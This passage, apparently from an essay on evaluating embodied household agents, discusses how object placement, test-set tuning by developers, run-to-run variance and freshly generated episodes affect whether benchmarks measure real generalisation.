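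A benchmark with random placements gives no credit to a robot that saves its owner time by looking for bowls in the cupboard first. The designer can instead keep most objects in their usual places and report separate scores for episodes with usual and unusual placements. Suppose the bowl is on its usual shelf in 70% of episodes. An agent that knows only the usual shelf succeeds in all of those and none of the rest, while one that checks that shelf first and then looks elsewhere succeeds in both. If the benchmark limits wrong attempts instead of steps, knowing the usual shelf still shortens the search but isn't enough to pass.

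The hardest objection to answer is that developers can train on any published test. Even using public data only to choose between versions of an agent can mislead. *On the Limits of Evaluating Embodied Agent Model Generalization Using Validation Sets* (Kim, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2022) presents an ALFRED agent that scored 13.8% on the public set of unseen rooms, ahead of two rivals at 12.6% and 9.7%. On the private test, also in unseen rooms, it scored 8.6%, while the rival that had scored 12.6% reached 15.4%. Success also varied by about 3 points between training runs of the same model, so the paper suggests averaging several runs before ranking methods.

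A private test limits this kind of tuning, but Kim and colleagues point out that it also makes failures hard to analyse. Generating new episodes for each evaluation is a better defence where the simulator allows it. If the shelf is random every time, even an agent trained on a million kitchens has to look for the bowl in the next one. This protects the ceilings that come from random requests and placements, but not the templates. Zhao and colleagues note that fine-tuning on InstructMove's own task families makes it hard to separate a general ability to follow instructions from adaptation to those tasks. A designer should therefore also keep some wordings, task types and orders of steps unpublished.
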